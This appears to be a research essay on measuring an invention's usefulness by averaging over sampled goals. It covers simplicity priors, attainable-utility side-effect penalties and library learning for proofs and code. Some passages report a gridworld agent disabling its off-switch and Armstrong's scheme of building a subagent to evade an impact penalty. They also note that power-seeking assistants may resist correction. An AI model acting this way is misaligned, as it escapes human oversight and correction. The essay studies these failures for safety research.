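K(g) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that calculates the goal g. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) defends giving more weight to functions with shorter programs. A uniform distribution puts nearly all its weight on functions that look random, whereas simplicity weighting favours functions with some structure, without favouring a particular class of them. Wolpert replies that a preference for short programs is an assumption about which problems will come up, so it does not refute the no-free-lunch theorem.

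Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same weights to define machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ, including its rewards, and V(π, μ) is the reward the agent π can expect in μ. A usefulness score would use the same kind of weights, but would keep the agent fixed and vary what it has. Legg and Hutter describe their measure as "in no way anthropocentric", which a designer without a model of human users would want.

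These weights fall very quickly as programs get longer. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. The goal "keep this light on" needs a short program, while "keep a person with diabetes well" needs a long one that describes blood sugar, a body and what being well means. If that program is 100 bits longer, the health goal gets less than a billionth of a billionth of the light goal's weight, and a glucose monitor scores almost nothing.

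The length of a program also depends on its language, which theorists fix by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs all the programs. Changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, which is harmless for some purposes. For example, a standard method for predicting sequences makes only a limited number of extra mistakes when the machine changes.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an agent's intelligence score can depend heavily on how the chosen distribution weights environments. They constructed a distribution that gives 99.9% of its weight to one environment, where the agent's first action earns it either the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. All other environments share the remaining 0.1%, so the distribution still covers every computable environment. An agent scores above 0.999 or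 below 0.001 depending on its first action.

Any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, can score almost as high as possible if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but found no satisfactory way to exclude them. Requiring that programs for an ordinary machine need few extra bits to run on the new one is not enough. On one of their rigged machines, these programs need only about 10 extra bits, yet AIXI sticks to an arbitrary routine as long as it expects an average reward above 0.001.

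The choice of machine may matter less when the machines are less contrived. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical test that runs agents on random programs for a very simple machine. Minor changes to the machine did not affect the overall results, but the researchers had tried only one basic machine and called this a single data point.

Even an ordinary choice of programming language could greatly change a usefulness score. A built-in map library makes travel goals shorter to write, and a medical library does the same for health goals. Shortening a goal by 20 bits multiplies its weight by about a million. Whoever chooses the libraries is therefore deciding what counts as useful, even though people don't appear in the formula.

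### How information about people gets in

The most direct way to make goals realistic is to take them from human records, such as journeys or requests for help:

D(g) = records of people pursuing g / all records

Records show what people managed to do, which is not always what they wanted to do. If no bus runs from the village to the hospital, few people make the trip, so a sampler based on past trips will undervalue the hospital line. This could reverse the result in the bottom row of the table for the residents who most need the bus.

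Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving possible goals from what large language models have learned about the world and human goals in general. They require only that every situation belongs to at least one goal. This condition is too weak to determine which goals to sample, because a list containing only the goal "let anything at all happen" satisfies it. Everyone always achieves that goal, so no invention could improve the score. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a poor choice of goals could lead to "wishful thinking".

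Goals from a language model may also differ from the ones people have. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked people and GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to come up with tasks. The model's tasks were less social, less physical and more abstract than people's, even when the researchers gave it information about personal values and thinking style. People rated its tasks as more fun and more novel. A usefulness score based on goals sampled this way might be too low for things that serve physical or social goals, such as a handrail or a village hall. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that plausible goals can be unrepresentative.

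Making the distribution of goals realistic puts information about people into it, but an uninformative distribution may put almost no weight on what people care about.

How serious this is depends on the kind of information. Population statistics, such as the share of trips that end at a hospital, describe people in general. Individual data, such as one resident's journeys or a reviewer's past decisions, can show what a particular person wants or which mistakes they often miss. Heitzig and Potham expect a general set of goals to need mostly statistical data, and think avoiding individual data reduces the risk from mistaken models of what people want.

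The amount of information can also be small. Suppose a council gives a design system ten goals, weighted in whole percentages that add up to 100. There are about four trillion ways to choose the weights, so they carry at most 42 bits, plus whatever the choice of goals reveals. Most of this information is about destinations, not how reviewers judge designs. If the council also gives the system the language model that produced the goals, the system gets a detailed model of humans. Keeping the language model separate and passing on only the list of weighted goals would preserve much of the benefit of an independent audit.

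But statistics about a population can also describe an individual. In a village with one diabetic resident, the share of trips to the diabetes clinic describes that resident. Heitzig and Potham also mention that an AI system could start with general goals and update their probabilities as it watches somebody act. The goals would then fit that person better, but the system would be inferring what that person currently wants, which sampling random goals was meant to avoid.

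## Tests of whether a few random goals can stand in for an unknown one

When a designer samples goals without any information about people, the resulting usefulness score is meaningful only if results that make the sampled goals easier to achieve usually make people's own goals easier to achieve too. The main evidence for this premise comes from experiments on side effects in 2019 and 2020, in which programs had to do a task without damaging things that their instructions didn't mention.

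### Why unrelated goals might rise and fall together

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues start from everyday experience. Someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly. In a factory, spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and breaking a machine interferes with everything the machine could have made. An accident that makes so many goals harder probably also affects the goal the designers had in mind, even if they never managed to write it down. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner gave more extreme cases, saying that a dead agent can't achieve anything and a faster one can achieve most things more easily.

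A simple model shows how much a designer gains by sampling more goals. Suppose that an action's effects on attainable value vary equally for every goal, and that the effects on any two goals, including the unknown one, have correlation ρ. The correlation between the effect on the unknown goal and the average effect on n sampled goals is then

ρ / √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If ρ is 0.5, the correlation with the unknown goal is 0.5 for one sampled goal, 0.65 for the average of five and 0.70 for the average of thirty. It stays below 0.71 however many goals are sampled, which leaves at least half of the variation in the unknown goal unexplained. So if five goals work about as well as thirty, the goals probably have a lot in common, but their average may still be a poor guide to the unknown goal.

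### How the penalty works

Turner and colleagues call their penalty on changes in ability attainable utility preservation, and the goals it uses auxiliary goals. For an action a in situation s, the program receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, nothing)

R is the reward for the task, and λ controls how much the penalty counts. Q_i(s, a) is the attainable value for auxiliary goal i if the program takes action a and then pursues that goal as well as possible. Q_i(s, nothing) is the same quantity if the program does nothing for one step before pursuing the goal.

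For example, suppose three auxiliary goals have attainable values of 10, 8 and 6 if a robot does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner would change them to 4, 8 and 9. The changes are 6, 0 and 3, so the penalty is 9 and the scale is 24. With λ at 0.67, the push reduces the robot's reward by 0.25, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the task. The gain on the third goal adds to the penalty instead of offsetting the loss on the first.

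Dividing by the scale makes λ easier to set. In the experiments, reaching the target ended the run, so the program could no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the whole scale, which became λ after dividing by the scale and multiplying by λ. A program that earned 1 for the task was left with 1 − λ, and with λ above 1, it never finished. Designers can start with a high λ and lower it until the program does something useful, which is safer than starting low and raising it after an accident.

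### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of a few squares. Each auxiliary goal gave every possible state of the world a random value between 0 and 1, and the program had 30 such goals by default. In one world, taking the shortest route to the target meant pushing a crate into a corner where the program could not retrieve it. In another, the shortest route meant running into a pacing person. The program took both shortcuts without the penalty but neither with it.

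Five auxiliary goals were enough to discourage the side effect. Turner and colleagues argue that if attainable values for different goals were unrelated, they would have had to generate an enormous number of goals before one happened to discourage it.

This is evidence of correlation, but the test was lenient because the safe route was only slightly longer, so even a weak signal could change the program's route. Suppose that pushing the crate into the corner cuts the number of arrangements the program can still reach from 40 to 20. The best of 40 random values averages 0.976 and the best of 20 averages 0.952, so average attainable value falls by about 2.4%. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is about 1.6% of the reward for reaching the target. The program discounted rewards by only 0.4% per step, so a detour of two extra steps reduces that reward by 0.8%, about half the penalty.

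The goals also covered every state of a tiny world, including every position of the crate. The designers didn't have to know that the crate mattered, but they did have to include it in their description of the world.

The simplest version of the method failed in a world where the program would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled an off-switch. The program disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues explain the failure with a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the program stays on. With their discount, disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the calculation assumes that the program will then pursue the auxiliary goal and disable the switch. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250.

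A longer comparison, called a rollout, solved this problem. The program predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. With rollouts, it left the switch alone and passed all five tests, but it needed a perfect model of its world to make the predictions.

The random goals were probably not the reason for the newer method's success on the harder tests. An older method, which penalised losses in the program's ability to reach each state, failed two of the five tests. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used the same comparison with doing nothing and also penalised gains. The advantage of random goals is that they need less computation, because the older method has to work out how easily the program can get from every state to every other, which is impractical in a large world.

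### One goal in a larger world

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The program earned points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns did not affect its reward. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end differed from what they would have been if the program had never acted.

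Random values for billions of states would have been far too hard to learn from, so the researchers used an encoder (a network that compresses data) to generate one auxiliary goal. The program moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the encoder learned to summarise the program's observations in a single number, which became the reward for that goal. The program then spent a million steps learning to estimate attainable value for the goal before training on its task with the penalty.

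| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near sources of new cells | 39% | 111% |

A single random goal reduced side effects on all four tasks, but the size of the reduction is less certain. When the researchers returned to the first task to vary the settings, the same default version left 52% of the side effects, compared with the 27.8% measured earlier. The programs in the table also faced only levels they had trained on. When every run took place on a new level, the setting with the best reward lowered the side-effect score from 5.04 to 3.95, about a fifth, while earning almost the same reward as a program without the penalty.

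Adding auxiliary goals made the results worse:

| Number of auxiliary goals | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

With eight goals, the program caused little damage because it did almost nothing. The result with four goals is harder to explain, since the program lost most of its reward and still caused nearly as much damage as it did without a penalty. In the simple model above, where the program has the exact attainable value for each goal, extra goals can only help. Here the program had to estimate each value with a separate network. Errors in these estimates might explain the result, but Turner and colleagues had no firm explanation.

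They also replaced the encoder with a random projection, a random formula that turns a coarse version of the program's view into one number. This is closer to sampling a goal blindly. It cut side effects by 48% on the task near the sources of new cells, but only slightly on the other three tasks. Much of the success seems to depend on what the encoder learned about the game. The encoder learned nothing about people, but a goal based on the game's regularities is not fully arbitrary.

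The penalty may also have helped the program learn. On the first task, a program without the penalty needed about two million training steps to reach its final reward. The penalised program reached the same reward after about 1.4 million steps on the task, then surpassed it. Researchers often add extra rewards to guide learning, but they normally need to know the task to design them. If an uninformative goal happened to guide learning too, the higher rewards in the first table are evidence of that effect and don't show that different goals rise and fall together.

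### Paying for ability instead of penalising change

The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues is closer to a usefulness score because it rewards ability. The program estimates its average ability from ten sampled goals, each of which is to reach a particular state. Krakovna and colleagues expected these simple goals to cover more complicated ones. For example, a program that avoids breaking either of two vases can still do a task that needs both.

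For comparison, another program was rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state, which amounts to using a single, fixed goal. The fixed goal worked when the program could avoid a vase by going round it. It failed when a box blocked the way, because the program could not restore the starting state after moving the box in any direction. The fixed goal therefore gave it no reason to prefer one direction over another, so it took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner. The program with sampled goals pushed the box to the side, where it could still move it later.

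One goal is therefore a poor substitute for the others once the task has made it unattainable. Sampling several goals protects against this without anyone having to guess which will remain attainable.

The exact version of the method avoided every side effect in the three worlds where Krakovna and colleagues could run it. It ran out of memory in a fourth, larger world with three boxes and three coins. There, a version that used a network to estimate attainable value caused 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for a program with no extra reward. In the vase world, the network version caused 0.12 side effects per run, while the exact version caused none. Most of the remaining errors came from estimating how well the program could achieve the sampled goals, rather than from the sampling itself.

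### From avoiding damage to being useful

The penalty and the usefulness score use the same changes in attainable value but average them differently. The penalty averages the size of each change, while the score lets gains and losses cancel. In the crate example, the average size is 3 and the average change is −1. The two are related by

average of |change| ≥ |average change|

*Attainable Utility Preservation* uses this inequality to argue that the penalty limits how much power a program can gain or lose. The inequality also means that a program with a penalty close to zero has a usefulness score close to zero, if both are calculated with the same goals, solver and baseline. We can therefore learn little about designs with high scores from the programs that did well in these experiments.

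The correlation may also be weaker for improvements than for accidents. Shutting a program down prevents it from achieving any goal, but few inventions help with every goal. Searching for the highest score also relies more on the correlation than avoiding damage does, because it selects extreme designs. Suppose that the correlation between average gain and gain for the unknown goal is 0.7 across ordinary designs. If the relationship is linear, designs that score three standard deviations above the mean on average gain should average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean for the unknown goal. But the relationship may not hold among extreme designs, especially if the highest scores go to whichever designs gather the most power.

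Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give the best theoretical reason for maximising average ability. They consider an assistant that doesn't yet know its true goal but will learn it later, like a driver waiting for a customer or a restaurant preparing for its first order. If the assistant has the same probability p of learning the goal at each step, its best policy until then is to maximise, with an adjusted discount,

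(1 − p) × average reward + p × average attainable value

Both averages are over the goals it might turn out to have. If every state has the same average reward, as it does when rewards are independent and identically distributed, only the second term matters. The driver should then wait where the average customer is easiest to reach.

Like Kreps's theorem about menus, this one assumes that the true goal comes from the distribution the assistant averages over, so it justifies preparing for goals that somebody might turn out to have, not for nonsense goals. Turner and colleagues also warn that an assistant that maximises its own ability may stop people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach it.

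They also proposed a more direct test of the premise. A program acts for ten steps without seeing a set of held-out goals. Its score is the reward it would have collected under those goals, plus how well it could pursue them from where it ended up. A similar test of the usefulness score would have a system choose a tool using one set of goals, then measure how much the tool helped with goals people had supplied separately.

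All these experiments measure what the program itself can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method both protect the agent's own options. Turner defended this on AXRP by arguing that if people can still correct a robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much people can lose. Turner added that the robot's abilities don't always match ours. For example, it might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person. A tool for people has to improve what they can do themselves, which none of these studies measured.

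The interview also covered how to describe the goals. For example, people care about the temperature of the air in a room, not the position of every molecule. Turner suggested writing auxiliary goals in the same format as the program's task, so that they refer to similar objects and features.

### Ways round the penalty

Comparing an action with doing nothing can fail to penalize damage that the agent has already set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent gets no further penalty for walking away. A rollout penalizes it for opening the door, but that penalty applies whether or not it closes the door afterwards.

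Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. This baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, but in the earlier experiments it also made an agent rescue a vase and then put the vase back to be broken. On AXRP, Turner discussed treating people's reactions differently from the wind, or treating steps towards the task differently from its intended results. He expected both distinctions to become messy and leave edge cases that an agent could exploit.

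Stuart Armstrong raised a more general objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. In Armstrong's main example, a robot builds a second robot and programs it to keep the first one's measured abilities constant whenever the first pursues an auxiliary goal. The second robot may otherwise do whatever serves the original task, while the first does nothing forever, which incurs no penalty.

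Longer rollouts don't solve this, because the second robot can follow the same rule for whatever behaviour the rollout assumes. Comparing with inaction from the start works better, but it still fails to limit gains in power. A usefulness score could have a related weakness, because a device that helped only when somebody was pursuing one of the sampled goals would score well.

Turner replied by dropping the random goals and penalising the agent for becoming better at its own task. An agent would then have little reason to build a second robot that limited its ability to do that task. Krakovna objected that this gave up the main advantage of random goals, which probably cover many of the outcomes people care about. For example, an AI system that designs viruses would be penalised for reading biology textbooks but not for letting a virus escape, unless the escape made it better at designing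 viruses. Turner agreed that the new version would do badly in SafeLife, and that an agent able to restrict its own future actions could still undermine the method.

The objection matters less for the programs in the experiments, which could not build a second robot. Turner remained fairly optimistic about machines that physically handle nearby objects, but warned in a 2021 note added to *Attainable Utility Preservation* that effects on the other side of the world might not change any of the machine's estimated abilities. For very advanced AI, Turner also expected competing companies to weaken the penalty until it no longer protected anyone.

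### Later versions

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) judged the early results promising but found important problems unsolved. Later researchers have kept the form of the penalty more often than the random goals.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts this penalty for a system that can't observe everything around it. For a single decision, the system averages each auxiliary quantity over the situations it might be in, weighted by their estimated probabilities, and the penalty is the average change in these expected values. Keeping the penalty low is the fourth of five objectives in strict order of priority, after deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable and telling the truth, and before the ordinary task.

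Nayebi's auxiliary quantities can include whether the off-switch works, which a designer would choose because it matters to people. Nayebi proves that a system with these priorities accepts correction under stated assumptions, but the proofs don't test whether random goals can stand in for an unknown one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces attainable values with scores from chosen evaluators, such as smaller AI models, so its penalty doesn't need random goals.

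## Scoring theorems, code and tools by how many tasks they help

Mathematicians and programmers often make things mainly to help with later tasks. A lemma is a result proved for use in other proofs, and a library is a collection of functions or proved results that others can build on. In these fields, researchers can calculate something close to the usefulness score directly. The result being scored is a lemma, a function or a physical tool, the goals are tasks of one kind, and the solver is a program that attempts each task with and without the result. Using only one kind of task also makes it harder for a result to score well merely by increasing someone's general power.

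### What a lemma saves

To score a lemma, a program samples target theorems, proves each one with and without the lemma, and averages the savings:

U(lemma) = average over sampled theorems of [cost without the lemma − cost with it]

How much a lemma helps can be measured by the length of the finished proof or by the effort of finding it. A lemma may shorten a proof that was already easy to find, or help a program quickly find a long proof, so the choice of measure can affect how lemmas rank.

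In *Lemmas*, Rawson, Wernhard and colleagues (2023) measured how much a lemma helps to prove a theorem, using 312 logic problems that all use the same rule of inference. They added the lemma to the axioms, had a program prove the theorem again and counted how many search steps the lemma saved. The lemma with the greatest saving scored 1. A lemma scored −1 if it lengthened the search so much that the program no longer found a proof within the original limit. Measures that took less computation, such as how much the lemma would shrink an existing proof, gave worse results. Rawson and colleagues used the scores to train a model that predicts which lemmas will help with a particular theorem. They did not average over theorems, but such an average would use the same comparison between proving a theorem with and without the lemma.

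They then gave several proving programs the 200 lemmas with the best predictions for each problem. With 30 minutes per problem, leanCoP solved 113 problems instead of 77, the much stronger Vampire solved 283 instead of 263, and E solved 275 instead of 281. As with the battery and the glucose monitor, the value of a lemma depends on the solver. leanCoP, for example, cannot reuse one part of a proof in another, so ready-made lemmas gave it something it lacked.

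Adding lemmas can reduce the number of theorems a program proves, because each lemma gives the program another option to consider. A library's score is therefore not the sum of its lemmas' scores. In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* (2014), the proportion of theorems proved rose from 28.8% to 36.8% with 60,000 extra lemmas, but fell to 21.0% with all the available lemmas.

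### Including the cost of the library

The average saving leaves out the cost of the lemma itself. Researchers who study code often include it by treating a library as a form of compression:

total cost = size of the library + sum of the sizes of the solutions written with it

Suppose a lemma takes 20 lines to prove and saves 3 lines in each of 10 proofs. The proofs shrink by 30 lines, so adding the lemma to the library reduces the total by 10. If only six proofs used the lemma, they would save 18 lines and the total would rise by 2.

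Unlike the average saving, this calculation depends on how many tasks there will be. If only one theorem in 50 can use the lemma, it saves an average of 0.06 lines per theorem, and mathematicians have to prove about 333 theorems before the lemma has saved as many lines as it took to write.

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that learns a library in this way. It writes short programs to solve a set of tasks, looks for parts that the programs have in common, and adds a part to the library if this reduces

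−log P(L) + Σ min [−log P(x|ρ) − log P(ρ|L)]

Here −log P(L) is the size of the library L, and −log P(ρ|L) is the size of a program ρ written with it. The term −log P(x|ρ) measures how badly the program fits task x, and is zero if the program solves the task exactly. The sum runs over the tasks. For each task, the system takes the minimum over ways of rewriting the same program, because two programs can share an idea without sharing any text. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list may look nothing like one that subtracts 1 from every number. After rewriting, both contain a general instruction to do something to each item, and the system can add that instruction to the library.

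A good library also makes solutions easier to find. DreamCoder's program for sorting a list uses five function calls. The same program needs 32 when written with only the instructions the system started with, and a brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find that version.

Ellis and colleagues note that the difficulty of a search is roughly b^d, where b is the number of plausible functions at each step and d is the length of the program. If b is 10 and d is 8, there are 100 million possibilities. If a new function raises b to 11 but shortens the program to six steps, the number falls to about 1.8 million. On a task where the new function doesn't help, the program still has eight steps, so the number more than doubles to 214 million.

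Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 128 automatically generated text-editing tasks, such as turning a full name into initials, and tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 programming competition. With ten minutes for each problem, it solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% afterwards. This is close to the test that the side-effect experiments lacked, because the system used one set of tasks to choose what to keep, and the researchers measured the benefit on tasks from elsewhere.

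The system also trained a neural network to guide its search, so the library was not the only cause of the improvement. But across the kinds of task Ellis and colleagues compared, the full system solved more unseen tasks than versions without a learned library or without the network. It also did better than versions that stored whole solutions instead of looking for shared parts.

### Why counting uses is misleading

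Counting how often other proofs use a lemma takes much less computation than proving everything twice, but it rewards trivial lemmas. Suppose 200 proofs use the lemma x + 0 = x, and each could do without it at no extra length. The lemma saves nothing, yet it has twenty times as many uses as the 20-line lemma in the earlier example, which saves 30 lines. A system that maximised uses could also raise its count by splitting one substantial lemma into a chain of tiny ones, each used to prove the next.

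A better measure is the marginal saving, which is how much the total length would grow if someone removed a lemma and rewrote the proofs without it. Removing x + 0 = x makes no proof longer. This measure also handles duplicates. Suppose a library contains two versions of the 20-line lemma, each used by five proofs. Counting uses makes both look useful, but removing either one saves 20 lines, because its five proofs can use the other. Someone who cleans up the library must recalculate after each removal, since removing both would make the proofs 30 lines longer.

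A designer should not simply ban lemmas that look trivial, because they can still help a solver. Some of the new proofs in *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* depended on easy special cases of general theorems. One helpful lemma was almost identical to an existing theorem, but its form probably suited the proving program better. A person would have learned little from it, but adding it to the library still reduced the solver's work.

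Marginal value matters for physical tools too. *Learning to Design and Use Tools for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) describes a system that designs simple tools for a robot arm, such as an L-shaped hook for fetching a cube, and learns to use them. The researchers tried four of its tools on 12 tasks, each with the cube in a different starting position. Tool 1 worked on ten tasks, more than any other tool, and tool 4 worked on the two where tool 1 failed. A robot that already has tool 1 therefore gains two tasks from tool 4, and a robot that has both gains none from the other two tools.

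Other design systems start from a particular task. *Fit2Form* (2020) generates a pair of gripper fingers that hold a given object more stably and robustly than general-purpose designs do. *RobotSmith* (2025) designs a tool from a plain-language task description, such as "lift a bowl", and a task-specific reward. In such systems, the tool's purpose has to be specified. Averaging over many objects would remove that requirement, but it might favour a general-purpose gripper over fingers that hold one important object very well.

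### Useful theorems and interesting theorems

An AI system that explores mathematics without a set problem has to decide which results to keep. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) proposes a standard based on compression. A good set of theorems is short, but many other statements can be proved from it in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if adding it improves this balance. Joining many theorems with "and" doesn't help, because the combined theorem is about as long as its parts put together. An ugly variant of a known theorem doesn't help either, unless it is shorter or makes other proofs easier.

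The standard does not require people to label theorems as interesting, although Bengio and Whitammer think it would probably help to train the system first on theorems that people find interesting. They acknowledge that the full calculation takes too much computation, and suggest looking instead at how, and how often, other proofs use a theorem. Only counting uses brings back the problem with trivial lemmas.

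The score also depends on which provable statements count. There are infinitely many correct sums, and hardly anyone needs most of them. Choosing which statements to count is the same problem as choosing a goal distribution. For a related measure, how well a system can guess whether a statement is provable, Bengio and Whitammer suggest testing on part of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. People decide what goes into Mathlib, so the test would reflect their interests.

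Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) explicitly relied on human interests in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. Their system starts with a few concepts, such as zero and equality, and builds new definitions and conjectures from them. It earns a point for each item it rediscovers from a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems in a number theory textbook. A language model writes small programs that score how interesting each new concept is, and an evolutionary search keeps the programs that lead to the most points.

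Starting from basic arithmetic, a system that chose its steps at random found 4.4 of the 180 items per 60-second run. The best hand-written measure, which favours concepts that take few steps to construct, found 8.6, and the best learned measures found about 24 on average. Tsoukalas and colleagues used the same 180 items to select the measures and to evaluate them, so the result shows that a program can learn to rediscover this textbook's concepts, but not that it can recognise useful mathematics in general. The concept "equals" is useful for building other concepts early on, but one learned measure rated it so highly that the system produced too many redundant or empty statements.

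Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested whether later use predicts which theorems in Mathlib mathematicians single out. The test scored each measure by how often it ranked a theorem they had singled out above one they had not, so guessing would score 50%. Measures of later use scored 58% for theorems that Mathlib's contributors describe as main results, and 63% for theorems on curated lists or with well-known names. Features available as soon as a theorem is proved, such as the length of its proof, scored 78% to 83%. Adding later use to these features made no difference.

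For definitions, later use succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 61% for features available when the definition was written. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. A famous theorem may end a line of work, so a low usefulness score would not make it a poor theorem. A designer who wants to know which theorems mathematicians admire cannot rely on how much other proofs use them.

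### Whether AI systems reuse what they write

A library is worth building only if someone reuses its contents, and early AI systems rarely did. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems that seemed to solve more mathematics problems because they built libraries. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but in the records of its successful proofs, only one lemma appeared word for word in more than one solution, and it appeared in two. TroVE, which writes Python functions, kept 15 functions and successfully reused them three times in 3,201 test questions.

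Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then prevented the systems from sharing anything between problems. On 12 problems, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer without sharing. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four subjects they tested. The improvements in the original studies probably came from repeated attempts and correcting mistakes. The test questions may also have been poorly suited to showing reuse, because they were varied and Python's standard libraries already covered much of what they had in common.

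Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, repeated the study of LEGO-Prover with newer language models. LEGO-Prover sometimes copied lemmas from its library into proofs, but each lemma tended to be relevant to only one problem. With OpenAI's o3-mini and the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 27.8% of a set of problems, while a simpler method without a library solved 19.4%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about 14 times as much computing, and with equal computing it solved only 15.3%. A fair score therefore has to include the computing used to build the library as well as the library's size.

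More recent evidence is more favourable. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, describe a Lean library of about 1.7 million lines, written by AI agents, on the mathematics of numerical computing. They took 60 statements from research papers and had an AI agent prove each one three times with the library and three times without it. A language model also identified which library results would help with each statement, counting a result only if proving it again would take significant effort and Mathlib had no convenient equivalent. This kept trivial results from affecting how they grouped the tasks.

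| Helpful results in the library | Tasks | Time | Tokens | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | +2.6% | +10.5% | +1.8% |
| One | 20 | −56.8% | −38.8% | −41.7% |
| Two or more | 10 | −61.8% | −56.7% | −59.1% |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and their number is a rough measure of how much computing it uses. If the tasks would each take about the same number of tokens without the library, the library saves tokens overall when it has a helpful result for at least one task in five. With fewer such tasks, searching the library uses more tokens than the helpful results save. The library's score can therefore be positive or negative, depending on which tasks an evaluator samples.

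All 360 attempts produced a proof, so the library would score zero if the score ignored time and computing.

The agent in that experiment was proving statements close to the library's subject. To see whether AI-written libraries are built for reuse more generally, *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared four of them with Mathlib and two other human-written libraries. In two of the AI-written libraries, 51% and 61% of the text was in items that the library used exactly once. The other two, at 37% and 42%, were within the range for the human-written libraries, 31% to 43%.

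The AI-written libraries also marked 14% to 37% of their items as private, which prevents other files from using them. The human-written libraries marked at most 4%. The AI systems also tended to prove intermediate facts inside long proofs, where no other proof could use them. This may partly reflect the purpose of the libraries, because Mathlib's contributors do the same in one-off proofs. But those contributors rarely marked items as private, even in one-off proofs. Mathlib is also older and better maintained than the other six libraries, so age may explain part of the gap between it and the AI-written ones.

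Internal counts can also miss much of a good library's value. Of the libraries in the study, Mathlib has the largest share of items that nothing else inside it uses, because many of its results are meant for people working on other projects.

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) argues that leading AI models now write acceptable proofs but are noticeably weaker at writing good libraries, because a library's quality depends on judgements about the whole. AI is better at extracting a reusable lemma from an existing proof, a local change that a computer can check. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), a study of an expert's review of a largely automated project, similarly distinguishes complaints that an AI system can fix automatically from those that require judgement about future reuse. Measuring savings on sampled tasks could replace some of this judgement if the sample resembled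 the tasks people will later have.

### Where the tasks came from

In nearly all of these studies, people chose the tasks:

| Study | Tasks | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Rawson and colleagues | 312 logic problems | A standard collection for testing proving programs, plus variants |
| Ellis and colleagues, text editing | 108 problems | A programming competition |
| Ellis and colleagues, physics | 60 laws and identities | Revision sheets for exams |
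| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 180 mathematical items | A number theory textbook |
| Fountoulakis and colleagues | 60 statements | 54 research papers |
| *Learning to Design and Use Tools for Robotic Manipulation* | 12 cube-fetching tasks | Starting positions on a grid |

The grid positions contain almost no information about what people want, although people did choose the task of fetching a cube. The other collections contain much more information about what people want. A textbook or a set of research papers reflects many decisions about which statements are worth proving, so a lemma that scores well on them helps with the kinds of things mathematicians already care about. This probably makes the scores more meaningful, but it also puts information about people into them.

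That information reveals little about how a particular reviewer might be fooled, but it favours established subjects. If nobody has yet stated any theorems about a new concept, a lemma about that concept can't help with anything in a corpus of existing theorems, so it scores zero.

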